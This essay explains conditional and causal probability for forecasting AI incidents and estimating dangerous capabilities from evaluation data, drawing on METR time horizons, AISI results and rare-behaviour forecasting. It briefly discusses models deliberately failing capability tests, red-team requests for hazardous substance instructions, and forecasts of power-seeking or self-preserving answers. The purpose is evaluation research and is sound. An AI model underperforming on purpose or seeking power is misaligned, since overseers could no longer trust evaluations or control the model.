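Lewis's result separated two quantities that Stalnaker had treated as one. In Stalnaker (1980), *Letter to David Lewis*, which he had written in 1972, he suggested that the probability of a conditional is what people need when they are deciding what to do. If an action A could lead to outcomes S₁ to Sₙ, he defined its expected value as

$$u(A) = P(A > S_1)\,U(S_1) + \dots + P(A > S_n)\,U(S_n),$$

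where U is how good an outcome is and A > S means that S would happen if the person did A. He deliberately did not use P(S | A), because an action can be evidence of a good outcome without helping to bring it about. He wrote that "only an ostrich" would treat such evidence as a reason to act.

Stalnaker gives the example of a man deciding whether to smoke who thinks two explanations for the link between smoking and cancer are equally likely. Smoking may cause cancer, or a genetic tendency to cancer may go with a nervous disposition that also makes people want to smoke. If the genetic explanation is true, choosing not to smoke won't protect him, even though non-smokers get less cancer. The difference in cancer rates between smokers and non-smokers therefore overstates what he would gain by not smoking. He needs to compare the probability that he would get cancer if he were to smoke with the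 probability that he would get it if he were not to.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed this approach in 1978. In their account, a person making a major decision considers what would happen if she performed each possible act, then weighs the outcomes by the probabilities of these counterfactuals. This became one form of causal decision theory, which evaluates actions by what they cause. The probabilities have to vary with the action, or the reasoning goes wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who argues that studying is pointless whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying makes him more likely to pass. A developer would make the same mistake by arguing that safeguards are wasted whether or not there is going to be an incident.

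The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this kind of supposition. P(C | A) is the probability of C among cases where A happens, while P(C | do(A)) is the probability of C when someone makes A happen. To calculate the second, we start with a model of what causes what, remove whatever normally determines A, set A to the chosen value, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Arbital's *Causal decision theories* describes a similar procedure for working out what would have happened if Lee Harvey Oswald had not shot President Kennedy. We keep the past the same up to Oswald's decision, change the decision, and run events forward. If Oswald was acting alone, Kennedy probably survives. The evidential question is who shot Kennedy if Oswald didn't, and the answer is someone else, because we know that somebody shot him.

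In the release example, the operation removes the developers' habit of releasing most safe models and few risky ones. Writing *t* for the type of model, safe or risky, the two calculations are

$$P(\text{incident} \mid \text{released}) = \sum_t P(\text{incident} \mid \text{released}, t)\,P(t \mid \text{released}) \approx 4.4\%,$$

$$P(\text{incident} \mid do(\text{release})) = \sum_t P(\text{incident} \mid \text{released}, t)\,P(t) = 10.4\%.$$

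They differ only in how they weight the two types. About 9% of released models are risky, compared with 30% of all models.

Someone deciding whether to release a model, with no further evidence about it, should use the 10.4% rate. The rate among released models is only 4.4% because other developers ran checks before deciding to release, and releasing a model without those checks doesn't make it any safer. Suppose a release is worth 8 units and an incident does 100 units of harm. If she uses the 4.4% rate, she will expect to gain 3.6 units when she should expect to lose 2.4.

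If she has evidence about her model, the right figure changes. Suppose the developers in the example use a single safety test and release exactly the models that pass. The probability of an incident if she releases her model is then 4.4% when she knows it passed and 23.7% when she knows it failed. An insurer who covers only released models can also use the 4.4%, because all of those models passed the test.

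Philosophers still disagree about whether decisions should always depend on causes, but the release decision doesn't depend on this dispute. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that you would leave a second, smaller prize alone. Stalnaker would take both the box and the prize, since the million is already there or not, and then bet that it is missing. Critics reply that people who take only the closed box usually end up richer. In the release decision, if the decision-maker has no evidence about her model, and nothing about the model influences her choice, then her choice is no evidence about whether the model is safe. Even someone who always uses conditional probabilities should therefore arrive at 10.4%.

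The calculation assumes that "safe" and "risky" capture everything that affects both the release decision and the chance of an incident. If developers also release more readily when their customers are careful, the rates of 2% and 30% are partly due to that care, and releasing a model to everyone could lead to more incidents than the calculation predicts.

### One probability for each action

A developer usually has more than two options. Suppose it could also restrict its model to vetted users, and that keeping the model inside the company still carries a small risk. A report could then give a separate probability for each option, using invented rates for the two that are new:

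| Action | Chance of an incident if safe | Chance of an incident if risky | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide release | 2% | 30% | 10.4% |
| Release to vetted users | 1% | 6% | 2.5% |
| No release | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |

Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, argue for this kind of reporting in public services. They call a prediction of what will actually happen a forecast, and a prediction of what would happen under a particular action a projection. If Y¹ is the outcome when someone acts, Y⁰ is the outcome when nobody does, and D is 1 if someone acts and 0 otherwise, the actual outcome is

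$$Y = Y^1 D + Y^0(1-D).$$

A forecast of Y therefore includes a guess about what people will do, which is unhelpful to the people deciding what to do.

In a case based on a study from Pittsburgh, an algorithm predicted how likely pneumonia patients were to die. It gave patients with asthma a low risk. These patients did have a low death rate, but only because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the scores to decide whom to admit, they would have sent these patients home, where many more would have died. The low-risk prediction was therefore correct only if doctors kept sending patients with asthma to intensive care, rather than using the prediction as a reason to stop.

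Calling an AI model "low risk" can mislead. It may mean that the model is unlikely to cause harm whatever the company does, or only that harm is unlikely if the company keeps its current safeguards. A manager who assumes the first meaning might remove the safeguards that keep the risk low.

Projections also help people who want different things. Suppose a wide release is worth 8 units, a release to vetted users is worth 3, and no release is worth nothing. If an incident does 50 units of harm, wide release has the highest expected value. At 100 units, release to vetted users is best, and at 200, the company should not release the model. A developer and a regulator who disagree about how harmful an incident would be can use the same table and see where they differ. Zezulka and Genin contrast this with systems that only recommend an action. Such recommendations have somebody's values built in,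 so people with other values can't use them to work out what they would give up in a compromise.

Projections are harder to make than forecasts because nobody observes what would have happened under the other actions. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that the statistical methods have particular trouble with actions nobody has tried. Records of past releases would support the projection for wide release better than the one for a vetting scheme the company has just invented.

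### Why an action succeeds

Mellor and Bradley explain why a decision needs more than one conditional. A traveller is deciding whether to pay extra to fly first class. She would most like to fly first class without paying, so she will pay only if she believes both "if I pay, I will fly first class" and "if I don't pay, I won't". Paying is the right way to get the seat only if both are true. If the airline was going to upgrade her anyway, she gets the seat but wastes her money.

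Both conditionals have to be true whichever action she takes. Mellor and Bradley use this against theories on which a conditional has no truth value when its "if" clause is false. Once the traveller has paid, "if I don't pay, I won't fly first class" is not true on such a theory, so the theory can't explain why paying was necessary. On their account, to believe a conditional is to be disposed to infer the "then" clause from the "if" clause, and the conditional is true if that inference would not lead from a true belief to a false one. The airline's rules can make this inference safe whether or not she pays.

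Withholding a model prevents an incident only if releasing it would lead to one and withholding it would not. In the table, withholding reduces the chance of an incident from 10.4% to 0.3%. But if attackers could do nearly as much with a rival company's model, the chance without release might be 9%, and withholding would achieve much less. Readers of a report that gave only the 10.4% could not tell which situation the company was in.

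Mellor and Bradley mostly discuss people who are certain of the relevant conditionals, although they say their theory extends to uncertainty. Uncertainty raises an old objection. If releasing a risky model has a 30% chance of causing an incident, perhaps it is false that releasing it *would* cause one and also false that it *wouldn't*, since it might do either. Lewis took this view of "would" and "might". Mellor and Bradley reply that releasing the model could lead to only one course of events, which either includes an incident or doesn't. Exactly one of the two conditionals is therefore true, though we may be unable to find out which.

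Their reply will not persuade anyone who thinks there is no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed, but this disagreement matters little for a prediction. On Mellor and Bradley's view, 10.4% is the probability that "if the company releases the model, there will be an incident" is true. Someone who sides with Lewis can read it as an average of the chances of an incident with a safe model and with a risky one.

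### Conditions that have probability zero

The formula for conditional probability divides by the probability of the condition, so it gives no answer when that probability is zero. If a company has firmly decided never to publish its model's weights (the files that would let anyone run it), P(incident | publication) is undefined. But a regulator might still want to know what publication would lead to, if only to judge how carefully the company should guard the files.

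Stalnaker noticed this problem in 1970. If we know a condition is false, a bet that depends on it has no sensible odds, because the parties are certain to cancel the bet. But we can still reasonably think Kennedy would probably have won the 1964 election if he had lived. Stalnaker therefore extended the theory by treating conditional probability as basic, so that it can have a value even when the condition has probability zero.

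Another reply is that people should hardly ever give a real possibility a probability of zero. According to Lewis, someone who did so would have to bet against the possibility at any odds, and no later evidence could change her mind if she updated her beliefs in the usual way. A company's firm decision not to deploy a model rarely justifies this much confidence, since the board could change its mind or someone could steal the model's files.

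The interventional reading avoids the division. In the release example, the 10.4% depends on how many models are risky and on what each type does once it is released, and it would be the same if developers released no models. If developers had never released a risky model, the probability would still be defined, but their records would contain no evidence for the 30%, and the forecaster would need to get it from tests or from a theory of how incidents happen.

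### The choice of reference class

Suppose developers have released 40 models and 2 of them caused incidents, a rate of 5%. Both were among the 8 models that could operate software without supervision, so the rate in that group is 25%. The new model can also operate software without supervision, and it can hack better than any of the 40. It therefore belongs to three classes: released models, models that can operate software without supervision, and models that can hack this well, of which it is the only one. It is unclear which class should determine its probability of causing an incident.

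This is the reference class problem. It is most obvious for people who think of probabilities as frequencies, but the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that every major interpretation of probability faces some version of it. He responds by treating conditional probability as basic, as Stalnaker did. A model then has no single probability of causing an incident, only a probability given that it belongs to a particular class. On this view, 5% and 25% don't conflict, because they are conditional on different classes.

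A conditional prediction fits this response well because it has to state its condition, but a company must still choose which figure to act on. A good general rule is to use the narrowest class that reflects what the company knows about the model and still has enough cases to support an estimate. For the new model, the 25% is more relevant than the 5%, but it is based on only eight cases and doesn't account for the model's hacking skill. The report should state that any adjustment for that skill is a matter of judgement.

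Similarly, Zezulka and Genin note that a caseworker who knows job training reduces long-term unemployment on average still doesn't know whether to send a particular person on a course. Newer statistical methods can estimate the effect for smaller groups, but they need a lot of data and depend on assumptions that researchers have to defend in each case. Public employment services have records of thousands of people, but so few AI models have ever been at the frontier that these methods would have little data to work with.

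Narrowing the class can also make the readings of "if" give more similar rates. In the release example, risky models have a 30% incident rate whether developers chose to release them or someone releases them regardless. The rates differ, at 4.4% and 10.4%, only when the class includes both safe and risky models and the developers' choices change the proportion of each. If a report includes everything that influenced the decision to release, readers can use the rate among released models to predict what would happen with another release.

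### Predictions that change what they predict

People read predictions and act on them. If a report gives a high chance of an incident, customers may take more care and make the prediction too high. A low figure may make them careless. Suppose the actual chance of an incident, in percentage points, is

$$r = 12 - \frac{p}{2},$$

where *p* is the figure the developer publishes. If it publishes 12%, customers take precautions and the actual chance falls to 6%.

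The developer could look for a figure that remains correct after people react to it. Here that figure is 8%, because publishing it leads to a rate of 8%. Zezulka and Genin object that such accuracy can be harmful. Publishing 12% would have been inaccurate but would have led to fewer incidents. In the pneumonia case, an accurate prediction for asthmatics might be a middling risk, which would lead to middling care and only moderately good outcomes.

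A developer who cared only about preventing incidents might publish 20%, which would bring the rate down to 2%. This would probably stop working once customers noticed that incidents were ten times rarer than the reports suggested. Zezulka and Genin describe caseworkers who find that somebody has been adjusting their clients' risk scores to influence the caseworkers. They begin to second-guess the scores, and the adjustments stop working as intended. The 20% figure would also be useless to a regulator choosing between policies.

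Zezulka and Genin's solution is to publish projections. A developer could report a 12% chance of an incident if customers take no precautions and 3% if they monitor the model's actions. Customers who read this may start monitoring, so publication can change the number of incidents. But it needn't change the chance of an incident under either condition, so both predictions can remain correct.

This works only if publishing the prediction affects which action people choose but not how well that action works. Zezulka and Genin think this is usually realistic in the cases they discuss, but they describe how the assumption could fail. Doctors who learn that a patient should do well in hospital might become complacent and give worse care after admitting him. Similarly, a company that reads "3% with monitoring" might assign its least experienced staff to do the monitoring. The developer can guard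 against this by describing the monitoring in the condition, including how many people do it and how quickly they respond.

Attackers are a harder problem because they read reports too. If a developer publishes that one of its filters is weak against a certain kind of request, attackers may send more of those requests, which would raise the chance of an incident with the filter in place. The developer could assume attackers have read the report when estimating the risk, or give the detailed figures only to a regulator and to customers who need them.

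## Estimating the probability from test results

The simplest way to estimate the probability in a conditional prediction is to count successes in repeated trials. For example, AISI recorded 3 completions in 10 attempts for the April checkpoint of Mythos Preview on its cyber range. A forecaster predicting anything beyond those ten attempts has to add assumptions, which matter more the further the predicted case is from the test.

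### Repeated trials of one task

Three successes in ten is an observed rate of 30%, but models with very different underlying rates could produce it. The exact 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 7% to about 65%. At the lower limit, three or more successes in ten attempts would happen only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper limit, three or fewer would happen equally rarely. For the newer checkpoint, which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, the interval runs from about 26% to 88%.

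These intervals overlap so much that we can't tell from the two counts which checkpoint is better at this range. If the checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint's three completions of Cooling Tower, which the April version had never finished, are better evidence of improvement.

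The interval narrows slowly as the number of attempts grows. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, it runs from about 21% to 40%, and with 300 in 1,000, from about 27% to 33%. These intervals assume that the attempts are independent and that the model, the range and the set-up stay the same.

### When every attempt fails

Failures also put a limit on the rate. If a model fails all *n* attempts, the highest rate that is still plausible at the one-sided 95% level is the one at which *n* straight failures would happen 5% of the time:

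$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Sixty failures give an upper bound of about 4.9%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, evaluators need 2,995 failures in a row, and a single success raises the number of attempts needed to roughly 4,700. Running this many attempts is feasible for short questions, but on AISI's range, where each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, 2,995 attempts could use nearly 300 billion.

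In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn this reasoning into a formal test. Evaluators first choose a threshold, such as a success rate of 5%, and may call the capability absent only if their results would be very unlikely with a true rate at or above it. The test also needs enough power, meaning a good chance of reaching that conclusion when it is true. If the true rate is 1%, evaluators will see no successes in 60 attempts only 55% of the time, so they will often be unable to conclude that the rate is below 5%. If the threshold is 0.1%, even 60 failures in 60 attempts would not be enough to call the capability absent. Applying the test to published data, they found that several widely cited negative findings came from evaluations with too little power to support the policy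 claims based on them.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test, which lets evaluators stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. After each attempt, the evaluators compare how likely the results so far are under two hypotheses. In an invented example, the hypotheses are that the model succeeds 5% of the time and that it succeeds 1% of the time. Each failure multiplies the ratio in favour of 1% by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each success divides it by 5. The evaluators stop when the ratio reaches 19 to 1 in either direction, which keeps the chance of each kind of error to about 5%. If the true rate is 1%, they need about 110 attempts on average, compared with 181 for a fixed-length test with the same protection against error. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi estimate that sequential testing takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is truly absent.

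Testing for many capabilities raises the required number of trials again. If a model sits exactly at the threshold on 20 independent capabilities, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing the model, the chance that at least one test does so is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 20. The model must then fail 5,989 trials in a row on each capability to establish a bound of 0.1%, twice as many as before. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a version using the less strict Simes correction.

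The bound only covers how often the model succeeds with the prompts and tools used in the test, so no number of failures resolves the elicitation problem that Barnett and Thiergart raised. A model that fails on purpose, or that needs a prompt nobody tried, could fail 2,995 times and still succeed for an attacker on the first attempt.

### Success as a function of task length

Most users won't give a model the exact tasks it was tested on. To predict success on other tasks, evaluators need a feature that both sets of tasks share and that affects their difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the time a skilled person takes to complete a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

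METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. For some tasks it has to rely on experts' estimates instead. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that gives the probability of success for each task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which that probability is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%. These probabilities are conditional, and task length is part of the condition. A horizon doesn't measure how long the model can work by itself, since task length is based on human time and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

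On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports, an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two numbers are enough to recover the whole curve, because METR assumes a logistic shape. On a logistic curve, the odds of success (successes per failure) fall by the same factor each time the task length doubles. The odds are 4 to 1 at 27 minutes and 1 to 1 at 289 minutes. Since there are about 3.4 doublings between those lengths, each doubling multiplies the odds by about two-thirds. With *t* in minutes, the curve is

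$$P(\text{success} \mid t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/289)^{0.585}}.$$

This gives about 71% for a one-hour task and 43% for an eight-hour task.

Both percentages are less certain than they look. In a METR (2026) note on the method's limits, one of METR's main researchers stresses that the 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Across that interval, with the slope of the curve held fixed, the chance of success on a one-hour task would range from about 59% to 85%. The slope is uncertain too. The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately, and a model that gets better at long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

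Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested METR's assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with human time by fitting a flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and stays close to METR's line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. His curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's line. An 80% horizon in the flat range deserves particular caution, because a small change in the success rate there can change the horizon a lot.

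The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that if all the times were wrong in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. For Opus 4.5, that gives a range of about 2 to 11 hours. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's figures are therefore better evidence about the speed of progress than about one model's chance of completing one task, which a conditional prediction needs.

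A forecaster might also want to know the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time. The formula for Opus 4.5 gives about seven seconds, but this extends the assumed curve far beyond what the data can support. METR estimates in its note that a real measurement would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, which matches the rule for zero successes when applied to failures instead (299 straight successes put the failure rate below 1%). Almost none of the tasks could be allowed to be faulty. If 2% were impossible because of mistakes in writing them, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

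The Opus 4.5 figures are out of date. METR added the model in December 2025, has since moved to a larger set of tasks, and in March 2026 corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements. By May, the new tasks were also nearly too easy to measure the best models, and METR began warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's position as of November 2026 in its title, and adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's update added tasks that take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. METR found that models are still improving exponentially on some kinds of work but remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

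### What task length leaves out

Two tasks that each take a person an hour can differ in almost every other way. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and they are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. The people whose completion times METR used knew little about the project beforehand, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An engineer who already knows the code would often be faster, and might need much less than two hours for a task that METR counts as two hours.

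A model's time horizon depends heavily on the kind of work. In the note for METR, the researcher reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models process images poorly. Even among paid programming jobs, OpenAI found in one benchmark that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate. Price should be a fair guide to the hours involved, and the researcher still doesn't know why there was no correlation.

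OpenAI's internal figures show the same problem on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The success rate falls with task length, as METR's curve would suggest. But in a separate breakdown by type of task, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The type of task might therefore be a better single predictor of success than its length. The date also matters, since the rate for two-to-four-hour tasks was only 23% in March.

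The commentator Ramez Naam tries to measure the total gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates from company data that AI completes 80% of real tasks that take about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The horizons he compares these with are 41 and 33 times longer. Some of the gap may arise because he converted a general index of model capability into those horizons, and different people estimated the task lengths in different ways. Still, measurement error alone can't easily explain a gap this large, and the gap fits METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

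The curve can still be accurate for METR's tasks. A complete prediction from it would be: "If METR gives this model, with this software and token budget, a new task that is written in the same way as the others and would take a skilled newcomer an hour, there is a 71% chance that the model passes an automatic check." Shortening this to "the model can do one-hour tasks 71% of the time" leaves out most of the condition.

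### Demand and ability profiles

One improvement is to describe each task by several features instead of one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses a set of scales to rate what each task demands. According to *Scales++* (2025), a later paper that uses the method, GPT-4o rates each task from 0 to 5 on 18 dimensions, with a written rubric for each. The dimensions include logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, understanding other minds, and knowledge of the natural sciences.

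The ratings give each task a demand profile. Evaluators then measure how a model's success rate changes as each demand rises, which gives the model an ability profile on the same scales. Suppose two tasks each take a person an hour, so a prediction based on time horizon would give them the same probability of success. Checking a set of accounts might rate 4 for quantitative reasoning and 0 for spatial reasoning, while rearranging a floor plan might rate 1 for quantitative reasoning and 4 for spatial reasoning. A model that usually succeeds at quantitative demands up to level 5 but often fails at spatial demands above level 2 will probably succeed at the accounts and fail at the floor plan.

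To turn profiles into probabilities, the researchers train an "assessor", a program that takes a task's demand levels and predicts whether a particular model will succeed. They also rate how hard the answer is to guess, because a model with no relevant ability will still get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports that the assessor predicts results well on individual tasks it has not seen, including tasks from new benchmarks. It also reports that average scores predict individual results poorly, even within the benchmark they come from.

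Success on new benchmarks is the more valuable result because it is closer to what a customer needs. A bank could rate a sample of its own tasks on the same scales and get a prediction for each one without needing a banking benchmark. The profiles can also expose a misleading test. If a benchmark is meant to measure reasoning but its questions rate high on specialist knowledge, a low score may only mean that the model lacks that knowledge.

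The method depends on a language model's ratings, which may be as imprecise as those on Romero and colleagues' propensity scales. The scales also describe a task's cognitive demands but leave out the user, the tools, the safeguards and anyone working against the model. A forecaster would have to add those conditions separately. For attacks on a company's network, the response of the security staff may matter more than any of the 18 dimensions.

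### From one use to millions

The earlier formula for at least one occurrence in *N* independent uses, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, matters most when *p* is tiny and *N* is huge. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing some dangerous output on each use, the chance that it does so at least once in a million independent uses is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

An ordinary evaluation would almost certainly miss such a low rate. Testers who tried 1,000 requests would have a 99.9% chance of seeing no successes, and they would need about three million straight failures to conclude that the rate is below one in a million.

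The formula also assumes that uses are independent, but they often aren't. METR reports that on tasks of about 90 minutes to 3 hours, which are close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on the mixed ones. A customer who picks one of these tasks at random has a 50% chance of success on the first attempt. If that attempt fails, the chance on the second is only about 17%, because the model probably can't do the task. Ten attempts at the same task give a 67% chance of at least one success, compared with 99.9% if the attempts were independent.

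Dangerous requests vary in the same way, and some wordings are far more likely than others to get a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this variation to predict failures that never occurred in testing. It relies on each request's "elicitation probability", the probability that the model's output in response to that exact request shows the behaviour of interest. This probability may be above zero even for a request that the model nearly always refuses. Testers can measure it by sampling many outputs or, for one specific output, by calculating it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each token. The second method takes little compute, and testers can use it to detect a chance of one in a billion without waiting for the output to appear.

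If the *n* requests in a deployment have elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one bad output is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-p_i).$$

Much of this risk often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. A small test probably won't include requests as effective as the best ones in a large deployment, so Jones and colleagues estimate how the highest probabilities grow as the number of requests increases. They convert each elicitation probability into a score,

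$$\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i),$$

and rank the requests. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with record highs and lows, implies that for many kinds of data the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score will be close to a straight line at the top end. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to a larger deployment. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the distribution that produces such a line.

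For example, suppose the top 1% of requests have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in 10⁸, and the top 0.1% have probabilities of at least 1 in 10⁶. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the line stays straight, the exponent will fall by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in rarity. The best request in 10,000 should then have an exponent of 4.5, or a probability of about 1 in 32,000, and the best in a million should have an exponent of about 2.5, or a probability of about 1 in 340. The developer would be predicting a fairly effective request after seeing only requests that almost never work.

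Jones and colleagues checked the method by generating 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 requests and compared them with what happened in much larger sets. As a baseline, they used a simpler method that fits a standard bell-shaped curve to all the scores instead of concentrating on the highest ones. Both methods made errors that are easiest to read as multiples:

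| Forecast for specific harmful outputs or keywords | Typical error, Gumbel-tail method | Typical error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the deployment | About 50 times too high or low | About 250 times |
| Share of requests above a chosen elicitation probability | About 6 to 7 times | About 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one bad output, from 1,000 test requests | About 20 times | About 300 times |

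A few large misses explain part of the result in the first row, since 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Underestimates are the worse mistake for safety, and the Gumbel-tail method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

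The method was more accurate when a behaviour was common enough to measure by sampling whole answers. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were wrong by an average of 17 percentage points. Jones and colleagues also forecast whether any of 100,000 job descriptions, such as health assistant, would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 points, or 14 on questions where no description in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one. Multiple-choice answers may not predict well what a model does when it can act freely.

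A typical error of a factor of 20 is large for a final decision, since a forecast of 1% could easily mean 0.05% or 20%. But such a forecast is far more informative than a report that 1,000 requests produced no harmful answers, and a developer can use it to judge whether a failure is likely in the first week or almost never. The larger concern is that the test and the deployment used requests from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the mix of requests changes or when attackers learn from their failures, and their deployments were at most a thousand times larger than their tests. A developer can make the test requests more representative by drawing them from real traffic, though that traffic won't include jailbreaks invented later.

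### What a score assumes about capability

Each of these methods assumes something about how ability produces results. For example, METR's curve treats a task's length as its difficulty, and a simple average treats all questions as equally informative. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that no evaluator can avoid such assumptions and that most don't state them. They gave eight sets of language tasks to seven fairly small open models, with several wordings of each question, and analysed the same results in four ways borrowed from the study of human tests.

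Classical test theory uses the average score as the measure of ability. Item response theory gives more credit for success on hard questions, so two models with the same average can receive different ability estimates. A cognitive diagnostic model assigns the model a mastery level for each of several skills and assumes each question requires certain skills. A Bayesian network also lets some skills depend on others.

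Accuracy and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order, but their scores meant different things. One model was as accurate at recognising sarcasm as at choosing words from a category, but item response theory estimated a lower ability for sarcasm because the sarcasm questions were easier. The two skill-based approaches gave different estimates of social reasoning. The models did badly at recommending films and at judging causes. The diagnostic model could attribute the poor film recommendations only to weak social reasoning, so its estimate for that skill was low. The Bayesian network included world knowledge as a separate skill and attributed much of the poor performance to it, so its estimate for social reasoning was markedly higher.

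This disagreement affects predictions. Suppose a company wants to use one of these AI models to spot rude messages, which takes social reasoning but not much knowledge of films or causes. The Bayesian network would predict better results than the diagnostic model would from the same test answers. The company could find out which prediction was right by testing the AI model on some messages. Jo and Wilson don't claim that any of the four theories is correct, and they advise evaluators to repeat the analysis under other plausible theories and report where the conclusions change.

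Some critics would skip the theory and judge an evaluation only by how well it predicts real outcomes. Jo and Wilson agree that prediction matters but think an explicit theory helps people see what a score predicts. The critics are right if there are plenty of outcomes to check against. For a new use, or a disaster that has never happened, the forecaster has to rely mostly on assumptions.

Jo and Wilson also point out a flaw in ordinary confidence intervals. Statisticians usually treat a person's slips as random noise that averages out, but a language model may fail a question every time because of how the question is worded. If the same team writes all the questions in the same style, these errors can all bias the score in the same direction. An interval based only on the number of questions doesn't account for this bias, and adding more questions in that style won't reduce it.

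### Starting from a prior

*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* offers a way to include such doubts in the calculation. The evaluator starts with a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before seeing the results, and multiplies it by how likely the results would be if that hypothesis were true. The hypotheses here are about how the model does the task, for example by real arithmetic or by a shortcut. The evaluator also averages over "auxiliary factors", such as prompt format, that affect performance but aren't part of the ability.

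Return to the model that failed 60 times. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20% probability that it has the capability and thinks that, if it does, it would succeed on 30% of attempts with suitable prompts. If the prompts were certainly suitable, 60 failures would practically rule the capability out. But suppose there is a 25% chance that the prompts were of a kind that would make even a capable model fail every time. The probability that it has the capability is then

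$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.25}{0.20 \times 0.25 + 0.80 \times 1} \approx 6\%.$$

Another 6,000 failures with the same prompts would leave the probability that the model has the capability at 6%, since a capable model with bad prompts would fail those too. If a team of experts tried other prompts and still found nothing, and this reduced the chance of bad prompts from 25% to 5%, the probability would fall to about 1.2%. The calculation suggests that finding nothing in a thorough search is evidence that the capability is absent, but that repeating a poor search adds no further evidence. Barnett and Thiergart's argument leaves this possibility open.

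The 25% is a guess. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* argues that this is a bigger problem with language models than with people. Psychologists know a good deal about how people solve problems and how attention, motivation and memory affect their performance, so they can often tell from behaviour which explanation is right. Evaluators know much less about how a language model might be solving a problem or which incidental formatting details could impair its performance, so several explanations may fit the same behaviour equally well. The paper recommends looking at the model's internal workings to distinguish between them.

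A forecaster with a prior can fill in the first blank left open earlier, for ten more attempts by Mythos Preview on AISI's range. One who starts by treating every success rate as equally likely in effect adds one success and one failure to the count, and predicts (3 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 33%, for each attempt. A more sceptical forecaster might add one success and nine failures, because no earlier model had finished the range, and predict 20%. If AISI had instead recorded 300 successes in 1,000 attempts, both would predict about 30%.

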